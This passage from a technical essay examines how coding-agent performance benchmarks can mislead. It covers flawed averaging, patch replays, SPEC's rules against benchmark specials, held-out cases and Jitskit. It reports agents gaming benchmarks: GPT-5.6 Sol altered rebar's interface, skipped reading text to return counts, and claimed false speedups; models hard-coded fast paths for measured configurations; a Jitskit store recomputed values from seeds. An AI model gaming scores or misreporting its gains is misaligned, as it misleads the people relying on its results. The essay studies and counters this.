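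Published averages often leave out slowdowns. Shypula and colleagues count any program that became slower as 1×, and Liu and colleagues do the same in their geometric mean. This makes sense for separate programs, because the user can keep the old version of any program that got worse, but not for ten benchmarks of one program, because the user has to choose a single version for all ten. Counting slowdowns as 1× would give a 23% gain in the example.

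A few large gains can also make typical results look better than they are. Ye and colleagues reported a geometric mean speedup of 1.851× for their standalone functions, but the median was 1.117×, so at least half of the functions gained less than 12%. For functions inside real applications, the geometric mean was 1.864×, but the applications sped up by only 1.120× because each function accounts for only part of the running time. A suite of only small functions would not have shown that difference.

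### Replaying expert patches on other machines

GSO, SWE-fficiency and SWE-Perf each include a human expert's patch for every task. In a July 2026 audit, *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues checked whether these patches hold up on other hardware. They replayed all 740 patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, two with Intel processors and two with AMD, for 12 replays per patch. A patch counted as valid in a replay if it still met the condition that had qualified its task for the benchmark.

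| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Ran in every replay | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| Faster than the original code in every replay | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Valid in every replay | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |

SWE-Perf did worst because its gains were too small to stand out, even though its typical task varied by 1.41 percentage points across replays, less than in the other two sets. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gains were small because SWE-Perf times ordinary unit tests, which take 0.28 seconds on average, while the other two sets use workloads written to exercise the slow code. A project that times its test suite because it has no benchmarks can expect the same difficulty.

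GSO's 39 is less damning than it looks, because its condition requires a speedup of about 1.2× on every selected test and a single miss in 12 replays disqualifies a task. The expert's patch was faster every time in 91 of the 102 tasks. The audit also compares the expert's patch with the original code, whereas GSO scores an agent against the expert, so the audit doesn't refute Shetty and colleagues' claim that their scores are resilient to changes of machine.

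Ma and colleagues found 0.5% stability on fixed hardware, but 28 of the expert patches in SWE-fficiency failed to beat the original code in at least one replay. A project whose users have other processors therefore needs to time changes on those as well.

Chen and colleagues then compared the official rankings of eight agents that appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards. The two leaderboards ordered 9 of the 28 possible pairs of agents differently, and the agent using GPT-5 came seventh on one and second on the other. Scoring the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's pass-or-fail rule reduced the number of differently ordered pairs to 6, so the scoring rule explains some of the differences and the tasks presumably explain most of the rest.

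SWE-fficiency takes the harmonic mean of the ratios between the agent's speedup and the expert's, so each task counts in proportion to 1 divided by its ratio. This prevents one huge gain from hiding many small losses, but a few very low ratios can dominate the score. A task on which the agent matches the expert contributes 1 to the total. Doubling the expert's speedup lowers the contribution to 0.5, while a ratio of 0.001, the lowest the scoring allows, raises it to 1,000. One such failure outweighs the other 497 tasks combined if the agent matches the expert on all of them. Across the eight agents, the worst ten tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the total. When Chen and colleagues limited each task's contribution to 2, six of the eight agents changed rank, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to third.

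The audit also pooled ten public submissions. On 384 of the 450 valid tasks in GSO and SWE-fficiency, or 85.3%, at least one submission matched or beat the expert's patch. On the other 66, the best patch typically reached 85% to 88% of the expert's speedup. At least one submission beat the original code on 449 of the 450 tasks. No single agent did this well, and picking the best of ten results can mistake noise for speed. If all ten patches were exactly as fast as the expert's, at least one would almost always appear faster. Still, the submissions date from before May 2026, and newer agents are stronger, so matching the expert on these tasks is becoming a weak test.

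## How agents overfit to the benchmarks they are scored on

Steady timings and a sensible average show how fast a program runs on its benchmarks, but users run it on other inputs. An agent that works from benchmark scores can therefore make large gains that users never get. Two experiments published in August 2026 measured the difference between gains on the benchmarks and gains on other inputs.

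### A month on a regular-expression engine

Luu left OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol working for a month to build a regular-expression engine, called FRE, with a high score on rebar. The engine to beat was Rust's regex crate (a crate is a Rust package), which Luu considers the fastest general-purpose engine. He told the agent not to overfit to the benchmarks, but deliberately set up no serious safeguards beyond that because he wanted to see what would happen without them.

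After about two weeks, FRE roughly matched the crate on rebar. After two more, the agent reported that FRE was 1.4× as fast as the crate by geometric mean across all of rebar's benchmarks.

To check for overfitting, Luu needed searches that hadn't counted toward the agent's score. The first few public sets he looked at were already in rebar, and he didn't trust a model to write good new ones, so he used the benchmarks for ripgrep, a file-search tool that rebar's author, Andrew Gallant, also maintains. On these, FRE was about 10× slower than the crate. That figure excludes some searches in which the amount of work grew so much that Luu gave up waiting.

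Luu then told the agent that a held-out set existed and that he would judge FRE on it. The agent made the engine more general, and FRE was then 2.4× slower than the crate on the held-out searches. A coding agent had prepared the held-out set, though, and some of its benchmarks made little sense to Luu. On the ones that seemed to matter, FRE was 4× slower.

Shortly before publishing, Luu spent a minute checking the rebar result and found that it was wrong too. He had told the agent to run the benchmarks exactly as rebar runs them, but it had changed the interface in a way that allowed FRE extra optimisations. With that fixed, FRE was 1.5× slower than the crate on rebar, not 1.4× faster, so the altered interface had inflated the result by a factor of about 2.1.

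The correction makes the overfitting look smaller, since FRE was slower than the crate on both sets. It was 1.5× slower on rebar and 2.4× slower on the held-out set, a gap of only 1.6×. If FRE was already about 1.5× slower on rebar before Luu mentioned the held-out set, the gap was nearly 7× then. Luu concludes that telling the agent about the held-out set worked even better than he had first thought.

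After a few more hours, the agent claimed that FRE was 1.28× faster than the crate on rebar. Another minute of checking turned up several new shortcuts. One benchmark counts the matches of a pattern that matches the whole text exactly once, and FRE returned the count without reading the text. That count is right for practically any text, so a correctness test would pass it, but the benchmark is meant to time a search. In another benchmark, FRE searched many lines at once when it was supposed to search line by line. After Luu fixed these, FRE was 1.4× slower. The agent worked another night and reported that FRE was 1.5× faster, and Luu stopped there without checking that figure.

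### How much weight Luu's figures can bear

Luu set out to write the post in about half an hour and warns that its numbers are more likely than usual to be wrong. He looked at two benchmarks for a minute or two each and found a fault in each, so he expects others remain. The agent also kept changing FRE, so each figure describes the engine only as it was when measured.

Some choices behind the figures are also debatable. The geometric mean gives every rebar benchmark equal weight, although rebar's own documentation calls the suite "a biased barometer" and Luu says he knows almost nothing about how people use regular expressions in practice. He ran the held-out comparison on an ARM processor, and FRE had special code for its vector instructions, which he calls arguably unfair to the other engines.

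Luu reports the size of only one fault, which changed a result by a factor of about two. A 10× slowdown is therefore probably real, but the 1.6× gap between the two sets at the end is much less certain. The effect of mentioning a held-out set is also uncertain, because no second agent got the same extra time without being told about one. Luu had seen this work before, but he says he hasn't tried enough examples to know whether it works in general.

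FRE is better than the crate for some purposes, although the claim that it was faster in general was false. One of its modes compiles a pattern to machine code in advance, which can take several seconds. On held-out benchmarks that search repeatedly and exclude compilation time, this mode is faster than the crate. Someone who runs a few fixed patterns over huge amounts of text might reasonably choose this specialised mode.

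### Twenty-two tasks with one hidden configuration each

Gallego ran many short, controlled searches rather than one long one. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each worked on 22 GPU kernels, 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. The kernels were written in Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs, and ran on an Apple M1 Pro chip. The models' training data contained few Metal kernels of these kinds, so they couldn't simply copy known solutions.

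Each task comes with a slow but working kernel and four configurations. A configuration sets properties such as the input size, the number system used for arithmetic, or the distribution of the data. The harness scores every new kernel on three configurations and holds out the fourth. The kernel reads its settings at run time, and the task description specifies that the code should work for other settings too.

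In each round, the model gets its previous kernel and the best kernel so far, with the correctness and speed of each on the three measured configurations. It then writes a new kernel, which the harness keeps only if the combined score rises. After 10 to 15 rounds, the harness runs the final kernel on the held-out configuration for the first time.

Of the 65 completed runs, 53 produced a final kernel at least 1.05× faster than the starting one on the measured configurations. In 16 of those 53 runs (30%), the kernel was wrong or fell short of 1.05× on the held-out configuration. Opus and GPT-5.5 each had six of these failures, and Gemini had four.

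Gallego traced nine of the 16 to code tuned for the measured settings, two to wrong answers in code that never ran during the search, and three to strategies that suited the measured data or sizes. The other two were harmless. The table shows the speedup for four of the cryptographic tasks, first on the measured configurations and then on the held-out one.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
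|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck | 8.14× → 0.90× | 7.27× → 0.93× | 10.1× → 4.28× |
| Lookup check | 44.0× → 4.80× | 36.5× → wrong | 46.0× → 27.2× |
| Bucket sums | 8.36× → 1.18× | 6.87× → 1.02× | not completed |
| Carry-less multiplication | 2.10× → 0.34× | 3.44× → 4.13× | 4.25× → 4.49× |

At least one model failed in each row, but another did well in three of the four, so the held-out configurations weren't impossibly hard. The measured speedups were a poor guide to which kernel would fail. On the lookup check, all three models reached speedups of 36× to 46× on the measured configurations. On the held-out ones, one model gave wrong answers and the other two reached 4.8× and 27×.

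### A fast path for the measured value

Sumcheck is a step in a cryptographic proof that multiplies together the entries of several tables of numbers. The number of tables, *d*, is 2 in all three measured configurations. In its fourth round, Opus added a special branch for *d* = 2, which it called "the benchmark case" in its explanation. When *d* is 2, the kernel runs a short hand-written routine with three multiplications and no loop. For any other value, it runs a general loop that Opus had not tuned.

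The harness kept the kernel, which was 8.14× faster than the original. In the held-out configuration, *d* is 3 and the arithmetic uses a different prime number, so the kernel took the general path and ran at 0.90× the original's speed, making it a worse choice for anyone with three tables. The task description forbade building configuration values into the compiled program, but the kernel did not break this rule, because it read *d* at run time and only then branched on it.

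When Gallego repeated this run, Opus sped up multiplication for the measured prime instead of writing a special branch for *d* = 2. It left the routine for the other prime unchanged. The code ran 5.3× as fast on the measured configurations and 0.89× as fast on the held-out one, nearly the same slowdown as in the original run.

Code can overfit in this way without a branch, so a reviewer looking for suspicious conditions may find none. For carry-less multiplication (binary multiplication in which digits never carry), Opus rewrote a shared routine so that each GPU thread keeps a small table of 16 partial results. In the measured configurations, a thread contains three copies of the routine, and the kernel ran at 2.10× its original speed. In the held-out configuration, a thread contains 15 copies, which no longer fit in the processor's registers (its few fastest storage slots), and the kernel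 ran at 0.34× its original speed. Opus never mentioned the held-out configuration in ten rounds of reasoning. When Gallego repeated the run, all ten new kernels were correct but slower than the starting one.

Seven of the nine losses were modest, landing between 0.88× and 1.01×, so the user loses the advertised gain and perhaps a few per cent more. The other two, the carry-less kernel and a Fourier transform by GPT-5.5 that fell to 0.23×, were severe regressions.

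### A wrong constant on a path that never ran

The lookup check also does arithmetic with one of two primes, and every measured configuration uses the first. Gemini wrote fast code for both. Because division is slow, the code uses a standard trick that finds remainders by multiplying by a precomputed constant. For the second prime, this constant, about nine billion, was too large by 5.

That code never ran during the search, so the correctness checks did not test it. The kernel won with a 36.5× speedup but gave wrong answers on the held-out configuration. GPT-5.5 used the same trick with the right constant and kept a 27.2× speedup on that configuration.

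Opus made the other error of this kind, in a statistical simulation that the harness measured with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. Opus wrote a separate version of the code for each and sent any other number to the version for 32. The held-out configuration has 24 dimensions, so the kernel ran the code for 32 and failed.

A correctness check on the held-out configuration would have caught only these two of the 16 failures. The other 14 kernels gave correct answers there, and only timing them showed that the speedup was missing.

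### A strategy fitted to evenly spread data

The bucket task groups many elliptic-curve points into buckets and adds up the points in each. A number attached to each point determines its bucket, and in the measured configurations these numbers are random and evenly spread. Gemini assigned each bucket to one GPU worker, which adds that bucket's points one after another. With evenly spread data, a worker has about one point to handle at a time, and the kernel achieved a 6.87× speedup.

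The held-out configuration has the same size and settings as one of the measured ones, but its data is skewed so that a single bucket gets about 38% of the points. One worker has to process all the points in that bucket one after another, while most of the others have little to do. The speedup fell to 1.02× on this configuration.

Opus took a quite different approach to the same task, using a shared list sized for the number of points that evenly spread data would produce, with a slow fallback for when the list overflows. Skewed data makes the list overflow, and the speedup fell from 8.36× to 1.18×. Most of the gain was lost, but the run still counts among the wins that carried over because its speedup is above the 1.05× threshold.

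Real data is often skewed, so this failure could easily occur in real use. A benchmark suite can cover every size and setting the program accepts and still miss this failure if all its test data comes from the same random generator.

### Harmless failures and the wins that carried over

In the two harmless cases, the held-out configuration left little room for improvement. Opus sped up a simulation of sound waves by 1.26×, with most of the gain coming from a small grid where arithmetic was the bottleneck. On the held-out grid, the original and new kernels both ran at 97% of the speed that the memory allows. Gemini's speedup of a number-theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, failed to carry over for the same reason.

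The other 37 wins, or 70%, carried over. In four of them, the task description had disclosed the held-out configuration and the model wrote a special branch for it, so the remaining 33 better reflect general improvement. For example, on a task that adds up multiples of points on an elliptic curve, Opus's kernel was 2.70× faster on the measured curve and 2.71× faster on a different one. It reads the prime and a related constant at run time and uses the same code for any curve.

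Of the 19 such wins on the cryptographic tasks, nine had a larger speedup on the held-out configuration than on the measured ones, while three kept less than half of their measured speedup. An agent's reported speedup is therefore often real, but it is hard to tell from the score when it isn't.

The 30% figure is rough. Gallego ran each combination of model and task once, on one chip, and treating the 53 wins as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 44%. The division into types is also imprecise. An AI grader, Claude Fable 5, assigned the types, and Gallego reviewed the results. A second AI grader, which wasn't shown the first one's answers, agreed on 15 of 21 cases. It attributed two of the three strategy failures to noise, which leaves the bucket task as the only clear example of that type.

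### Why selection is enough

The acceptance rule is ordinary, and nobody told the models to exploit the benchmark, but the rule can still favour kernels that overfit. Suppose a model proposes two correct kernels. One is 3× faster on every configuration. The other is 8× faster on the three measured configurations and slightly slower on all others. The rule scores only the measured configurations, so it keeps the second kernel. It then compares every later kernel with that 8× score, so if the model proposes the general 3× improvement again, the rule rejects it.

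Specialised code often does better in such comparisons because it can skip work that the general case needs. For example, a routine for two tables doesn't need a loop over the tables. The score never falls when an unmeasured case gets slower, so the model has no reason to repair that case in later rounds. Each round is another chance to introduce a change of this kind, and FRE went through a month of rounds.

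The carry-less multiplication kernel is the best evidence that an agent can overfit without intending to. Opus made a reasonable change and the measured speed went up, but the change did harm in a configuration that never came up in the model's output. Gallego also proves that if programs can recognise which configuration they are running on, feedback on only which of two candidates scores higher is enough to inflate a score without real improvement.

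In other cases the models clearly tuned their code to the benchmark deliberately. The prompt gave them the scoring formula, and the feedback named each measured configuration. GPT-5.5 justified one of its branches by noting that "the benchmark sizes are already known". The models described this tuning openly and may have thought the task called for it. Such tuning is different from tampering with the timer or the tests.

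Gallego's experiment doesn't separate the effect of selection from what a model would write without it. Programmers often write fast paths for common cases, and a model trained on their code may do the same even without a score to raise. Comparing the results with runs in which the measured configurations changed each round would help show how much of the 30% is due to selecting on the same three.

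### Compiler makers and the SPEC rule

Engineers under pressure to score well have also overfitted to benchmarks by hand. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes suites of programs for comparing processors. It distributes them as source code, and whoever runs the test chooses the compiler, so a manufacturer can raise its score with a better compiler as well as a better chip.

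In the early 2000s, the computer maker Sun found a compiler optimisation that greatly sped up one of these programs, 179.art. Luu puts the gain at 12×, while McCalpin (2003), in *Sun breaks another SPEC benchmark*, gives 7.1× for some early systems. John McCalpin, who worked for Sun's competitor IBM, was writing about a second case, in which a new compiler option made a water simulation called 171.swim 4.6× faster. The overall score was a geometric mean of 14 programs, so the two optimisations together raised it by about 28%:

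$$(7.1 \times 4.6)^{1/14} \approx 1.28$$

The swim optimisation appeared to use a sound technique that McCalpin had helped to describe. The program carries part of the grid through several time steps while the data is in the cache, instead of reading the whole grid from memory for every step. McCalpin objected that the optimisation would probably stop working if someone wrote the simulation slightly differently. He asked how many ways of writing such a program a compiler has to handle before its optimisation no longer counts as a "benchmark special".

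For its 2017 suites, SPEC required that an optimisation "improve performance for a class of programs larger than" the suites themselves, and admitted that this is sometimes hard to judge. The rules for the 2026 suites explicitly ban benchmark specials, which SPEC defines as methods "artificially or narrowly tuned to a SPEC benchmark" in a way that doesn't reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code.

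The new rules also include two tests for classifying an optimisation. It counts as a benchmark special if it recognises a benchmark by name or file path, if the compiler contains parts of the benchmark's code or data, or if it depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark. It counts as legitimate if it speeds up at least one independent real-world program, or part of one, by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with it to the median of ten without. When an optimisation meets both tests or neither, the decision depends on a list of more subjective signs, such as whether its numerical settings would also be nearly optimal for some real program.

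The table of ten dates in the date parser would count as a benchmark special because it contains the benchmark's inputs. Opus's branch for *d* = 2 could well pass SPEC's test, since speeding up one independent program that uses two tables by 1.75% would be enough. The test checks whether an optimisation helps somewhere else, and a fast path for a common case often does. It doesn't check whether other programs get slower, so a project that used it for an agent would still need a limit on slowdowns.

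SPEC recently ruled that Intel's compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up 523.xalancbmk, a program that converts XML documents. It announced that it would publish no more results with this optimisation. It also attached a note to more than 2,500 existing results according to ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, or more than 2,600 according to Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*. Most were for a generation of server processors from 2022 and 2023.

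ServeTheHome compared one of these results with that of a newer, faster Intel processor tested with a compiler version that lacked the optimisation. The newer processor was ahead on nine of the ten programs but clearly behind on xalancbmk. The optimisation probably raised the overall score by only a few per cent, and Intel had removed it before SPEC added the notes.

SPEC has no independent auditor and relies partly on peer review. SPEC (2026) lists AMD, Arm, Intel and NVIDIA among the committee's members, so competing manufacturers have the expertise and a motive to check each other's results. An agent working alone in a loop has no competitor to check its claims.

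A big jump on one benchmark doesn't prove overfitting, however. In ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers*, upgrading the open-source compiler LLVM from version 20 to 22 made one program in the 2026 suites 63% to 129% faster, depending on the processor. The program runs queries on encrypted data. SPEC's rules allow such a gain if the change that caused it also helps other programs, but ServeTheHome could not identify which of LLVM's dozens of changes was responsible.

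## Held-out cases and how much benchmark coverage is enough

An agent's choices can't depend on inputs it never sees or hears about, so luck is as likely to lower the finished program's score on held-out cases as to raise it. Luck is more likely to raise the score on the measured cases, because the loop kept each change for doing well on them.

A held-out set protects against overfitting only as long as no result from it gets back to the agent. Suppose the agent submits a version, learns that it failed on the held-out inputs and tries again. Its next version depends slightly on those inputs, since the agent would have done something else after a pass. After fifty rounds, the held-out set is just another benchmark, even if the agent never saw the inputs. The same thing happens if an engineer runs ten agents and ships the program with the best held-out score. When Luu told his agent that FRE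 was doing badly on a held-out set, he made that set a little less useful as a check, though telling the agent was probably worthwhile.

### A bound on how far feedback can inflate a score

Gallego gives a theorem for this, with a proof that a computer has checked apart from two classical inequalities. A harness scores programs on $N$ cases. Each case earns a payoff between a fixed minimum and maximum, such as the program's speed as a fraction of what the hardware allows, and a wrong answer earns the minimum. The measured score is the average over the $N$ cases, and the true score is the average over all the inputs of interest. With probability at least $1-\beta$, no version the agent submits has a true score more than $r$ below its measured score, where

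$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

- $B$ is the range of the payoff, its maximum minus its minimum.
- $k$ is the total feedback the agent gets during the run, in bits. One yes-or-no answer is one bit.
- $N$ is the number of cases.
- $\beta$ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm.

The proof works by counting the programs the agent could submit. Apart from the agent's random choices, which are independent of the cases, each new version depends only on the feedback so far. With $k$ bits of feedback there are at most $2^{k+1}$ possible versions, and that list is fixed before the cases are drawn. For each version, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that the chance of its score on the cases exceeding its expected score by more than $r$ is at most $\beta/2^{k+1}$. Adding these chances over the whole list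 shows that the chance of this happening for at least one version is at most $\beta$, regardless of the agent's skill or intentions.

Take ten rounds with one bit of feedback each, three cases and $\beta = 0.05$:

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{11 \times 0.693 + 3.00}{2 \times 3}} \approx 1.33B$$

A score can't be wrong by more than $B$, so this certifies nothing. The table gives the number of cases that would bring $r$ down to $0.1B$. The first row applies Hoeffding's inequality to a single finished program.

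| Feedback from these cases during the search | Bits | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 150 |
| One yes or no in each of ten rounds | 10 | 530 |
| Three speeds at full precision in each of ten rounds | 1,920 | 67,000 |

At this precision, each extra bit requires about 35 more cases. The 1,920 bits in the last row are close to what Gallego's harness returned, and he had three measured cases per task. Nobody needs to collect 67,000 cases, though, because the bound has to hold for the most exploitative agent imaginable, and most of those bits are trailing digits that no real agent would use. In practice, 150 cases that an agent never hears about are worth more than 500 that it is scored on every round.

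The theorem assumes that the cases are independent random draws from the inputs of interest. Three hand-picked grid sizes are not random draws, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to Gallego's suites, as he points out. Ten nearly identical queries from one user don't count as ten independent cases. If the cases come from the wrong population, such as English text for a search tool whose users mostly search Russian, a large $N$ tightens the bound only for that population. The bound also covers only average performance, so a program can satisfy it and still do terribly on a kind of input that makes up 2% of the total.

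By the same inequality, the single held-out configuration in each of Gallego's tasks can't certify that a kernel is faster in general. It can still expose a failure, since one bad result is enough to refute that claim.

### Inflating a score with six answers

Gallego also describes an attack that shows the bound can't be improved by much. Suppose 48 cases fall into 12 recognisable types, such as input sizes, that are equally common in real use. By chance, the 48 cases might include five of type 1 and three of type 2. The agent writes a version that is faster on type 1 and slower on type 2 by the same amount, and the harness reports whether it beats the original. If it does, type 1 must be more common than type 2 among the 48 cases.

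Six such questions cover all 12 types in pairs. The agent then writes a final version that is fast on the more common type in each pair and slow on the other. In real use, the gains and losses cancel exactly. But in Gallego's simulation, which used the largest gains and losses the theorem allows, the score on the 48 cases rose by about 14 points out of 100. A real agent is unlikely to plan anything like this, but a loop that keeps whichever version scores higher can make the same kind of trade by accident.

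### Which held-out cases a model can guess

The descriptions of three of Gallego's 12 cryptographic tasks accidentally revealed the held-out configuration. Gallego then ran an experiment in which all three models repeated these tasks, once with the original description and once with the held-out details redacted, for a total of 18 runs.

When agents could see the details of the held-out configuration, four of the nine final kernels had a special branch for it. The same four pairings of model and task produced no such branch when the details were redacted. But redaction made little difference to how many kernels were correct and at least 1.05× faster on the held-out configuration (seven of nine with disclosure, eight of nine without). In a hashing task, for example, the held-out configuration uses the same core routine as the measured ones, so general improvements made it more than 10× faster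 anyway.

Disclosure seems to have mattered in one case, Kyber, an encryption scheme that does its arithmetic modulo 3,329. The held-out configuration uses 8,380,417, the modulus of a related signature scheme, and needs different arithmetic. On that configuration, GPT-5.5's kernel reached 2.31× with disclosure and 0.68× without. Gallego concludes that disclosure had hidden a failure to generalise. But this is one pair of runs, and the other two models did better without disclosure. Opus gave wrong answers with it and reached 2.29× without it, while Gemini reached 0.54× with it and 2.17× without. The experiment is good evidence that models write branches for values they read about, but weak evidence of how much those branches inflate results.

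Redaction doesn't help when the held-out value is on a short public list. In a task on chains of hashes, GPT-5.5 wrote a branch for the held-out width of 32 bytes even after redaction, because that is the usual width in a published standard. It also tuned the other widths, so its 20.8× speedup there was genuine. Common standards use only a handful of moduli, so a model can write a branch for each of those too.

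Unusual sizes were harder to guess. Two of GPT-5.5's kernels had fast paths for the measured grid sizes, which were all powers of two, and the held-out grids of 192 and 1,536 cells a side exposed both. The skewed data in the bucket task was harder still, because no parameter indicates the skew, so the code has no simple condition to branch on.

Gallego proves a version of this too. Suppose no single value turns up with probability above $\mu$, and the program has special branches for at most $L$ values, each of which shifts the payoff by at most $\delta$. Then

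$$\text{expected inflation} \leq 2\delta L\sqrt{\mu/N}$$

If the harness draws a size at random from about 100,000 possibilities, $\mu$ is about 0.00001. Even 128 branches scored on 2,048 cases could then inflate the score by only about $0.018\delta$. But the result covers only branches that test for individual values. A branch for all sizes above 50,000 can still exploit a random size, and so can a strategy that relies on evenly spread data. A harness therefore needs to vary the data as well as the size, and it is safest to generate both after the agent has finished.

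### Timing the held-out cases

Gallego recommends timing the held-out cases, because checking only for correct answers would have let through all nine kernels tuned for the measured settings. Eight of the nine ran slower than the original on the held-out configuration.

Gallego also recommends searching the source code for branches that test configuration values. The search takes seconds and flags every kernel in his study that overfitted through an explicit branch. It would have missed the carry-less multiplication kernel, which had no new branch, and the lookup kernel with the wrong constant. Finding faults like these requires running the code on new cases.

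### What 265 workloads per task cover

Held-out cases are only as good as the set they are drawn from, and most projects have to start with the benchmarks they already have. *FormulaCode* shows how much coverage existing benchmarks can provide. Its 957 tasks come from 70 scientific Python projects whose developers maintain their own benchmarks, and it times each change on an average of 265 workloads. The agent can see all of these workloads, so they aren't held out, but a shortcut that helps only one has little effect on an average over 265.

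Even so, the workloads cover only 41% of the code on average, and they don't measure changes in speed elsewhere. Code coverage is also a poor measure of how well the workloads represent different inputs. A workload can run every line of a sorting routine on shuffled numbers without testing how the routine performs on a nearly sorted list.

A broad suite reveals slowdowns that a single script would hide. On a subset of 108 tasks, the human experts' patches had an overall speedup of 1.104×, compared with 1.035× to 1.099× for seven agent set-ups using models from 2025. But the experts' patches caused considerable slowdowns on their worst workloads. A rule that rejects a change if any workload becomes 3% slower would presumably have rejected many of these patches.

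Part of that worst-case slowdown may be noise. If timings vary with a standard deviation of 2%, the worst of 265 unchanged workloads will look almost 6% slower, so a project with a large suite has to retime apparent slowdowns before it rejects a change.

*FormulaCode* also compares the value each workload returns with the value from the original code, so every timed input doubles as a correctness check. Other benchmark suites could easily do the same.

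GSO's hidden scripts instead cover several uses of the code that the expert changed. A language model wrote the scripts, and Shetty and colleagues kept only expert changes that made several of the scripts run faster. The scripts therefore sample uses that the expert's change helped, so a patch that slowed down an unrelated function could still pass. A project needs benchmarks that cover varied uses of the changed code and a broad suite for everything else.

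### How much of the running time the benchmarks stand for

A benchmark can show a real, general speedup that users never notice, because the program spends little of its time on that operation. If operation $i$ takes a share $w_i$ of the running time and becomes $g_i$ times faster, then

$$\text{share of running time saved} = \sum_i w_i\left(1 - \frac{1}{g_i}\right)$$

Making an operation 1.235× faster reduces total running time by 0.6% if the operation takes 3% of that time, and by 7.6% if it takes 40%. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, measured these shares for seven AI workloads. They divided GPU time into operations that standard libraries already run about as fast as the hardware allows, operations that a new kernel might speed up, and overhead such as copying. The last column of the table, calculated from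 the formula, gives the overall speedup if the improvable operations took no time.

| Workload | Share of time new kernels could reduce | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 70 billion parameters, answering | 8.9% | 1.10× |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters, training | 16.1% | 1.19× |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters, answering | 16.8% | 1.20× |
| Recommendation model, training | 41.9% | 1.72× |
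| Image classifier, classifying | 46.1% | 1.86× |
| Image classifier, training | 55.3% | 2.24× |
| Recommendation model, recommending | 58.2% | 2.39× |

On a standard set of 56 kernel problems, GPT-5.6 produced verified speedups on 22, with a median of 1.235×. Agarwal and colleagues also wrote 12 problems based on recommendation models, and GPT-5.6 beat the existing code on five of them, with a median speedup of 1.552×. Applying the rates from these 12 problems to the 58.2% gives a saving of 8.63% of the running time.

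The study projects a 1.32% saving for the largest language model, but this also uses the success rate and speedup from the recommendation problems. Using those from the standard problems gives a saving of about 0.7%. All these projections are rough. A single operation takes 37.4% of the recommendation model's time, so the real saving depends heavily on whether the agent can improve that operation. The study also used one type of GPU and one batch size per workload, and it assumes that no agent can beat the library routines, though a stronger one might.

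Any project can use this method by profiling its software in real use and checking what share of the running time its benchmarks cover. Coverage is good enough when the suite includes the operations that take most of the time, on inputs as varied as the real ones. A suite of 20 such workloads can be more useful than one of 500 that mostly tests code that takes little time in real use.

### Building a program for one workload

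Fitting code to particular cases has so far been a fault, but it can also be the purpose. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, which uses Claude Opus 4.7 to write a complete key-value store for one declared use. A key-value store is a database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. Companies normally use general-purpose stores, such as RocksDB or FASTER, which include code that any one user may never need.

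Jitskit starts from three "spec cards". One describes the hardware and memory limit, and another lists the properties the store must have, such as returning the last value saved. The third describes the workload, including the mix of reads and writes, the size of the values and how often the popular keys recur. The agents then write, test and revise the store over 50 rounds, at a median cost of $63.

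The resulting stores beat the best existing system on all 18 specifications, by 1.07× on data from Twitter and by up to 4.6× when almost every operation was a write. Many of the gains come from familiar techniques that suit one case. For a workload with many tiny values, for example, Jitskit kept values of up to seven bytes inside the index itself, so reading one took a single step. Tuning the existing systems didn't close the gap in the cases Liu, Krentsel and colleagues tried, though they didn't search exhaustively.

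### Two shortcuts in Jitskit's stores

One store suddenly became about six times faster after a dozen rounds without progress. Someone found this suspicious, read the code and discovered that the store no longer kept the values. The benchmark generated each value from its key and a small seed by a fixed formula, so the agent had the store keep only the seed and recompute the value at every read, which still gave the right answer every time. The remedy for Jitskit was to put hidden random data in the values so that no formula could reproduce them. Cui and colleagues prohibited the same trick in their own tasks by requiring a lookup to return a value that the program had actually inserted.

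The other shortcut appeared on a trace of real requests from Meta. A store normally runs each key through a hash function, which scrambles it into a position in a table. The keys in this trace were whole numbers with few gaps, so the agent used the number itself as the position. With text keys or widely spaced numbers, different keys would land in the same place and the store would silently return wrong values. A new test replaced the keys with a random rearrangement that the agent couldn't see, and the store failed it. Switching to a real hash function reduced the store's speed by 17%.

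That 17% may have been legitimate. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues argue that if the users' keys really are whole numbers with few gaps, someone should write this on the workload card, and then using the key as the position is sound specialisation. The same code can therefore be legitimate or not, depending on what has been promised about its inputs.

A declaration can also leave out requirements that everyone takes for granted. Jitskit timed each store for 30 seconds after loading it, and none of its stores reclaimed the space taken up by old data. Several would eventually fill a fixed amount of space and shut down, and one would overwrite old keys without warning. Another dropped writes in a rare situation that the tests didn't reach. FASTER reclaims space continuously, so some of Jitskit's advantage may come from skipping work that a longer test would have required. The workload card should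 also state that the store has to run for months.

### Luu's own searches as a workload

Luu tried specialisation on a smaller scale. His laptop held about a month of records of his coding agent's ripgrep searches. He had an agent tune FRE to some of these searches, then tested the tuned version on later ones.

After one pass, ripgrep with the tuned engine was 2% faster than the standard version on the later searches. In a separate experiment, compiling patterns to machine code while a search was running made held-out searches about 7% faster when they were long enough to benefit. These are early results, and the 2% could easily be noise. The set-up is sound, though, because about 94% of the search patterns occurred only once, and an engine that had merely memorised old patterns would have gained almost nothing on the later searches.

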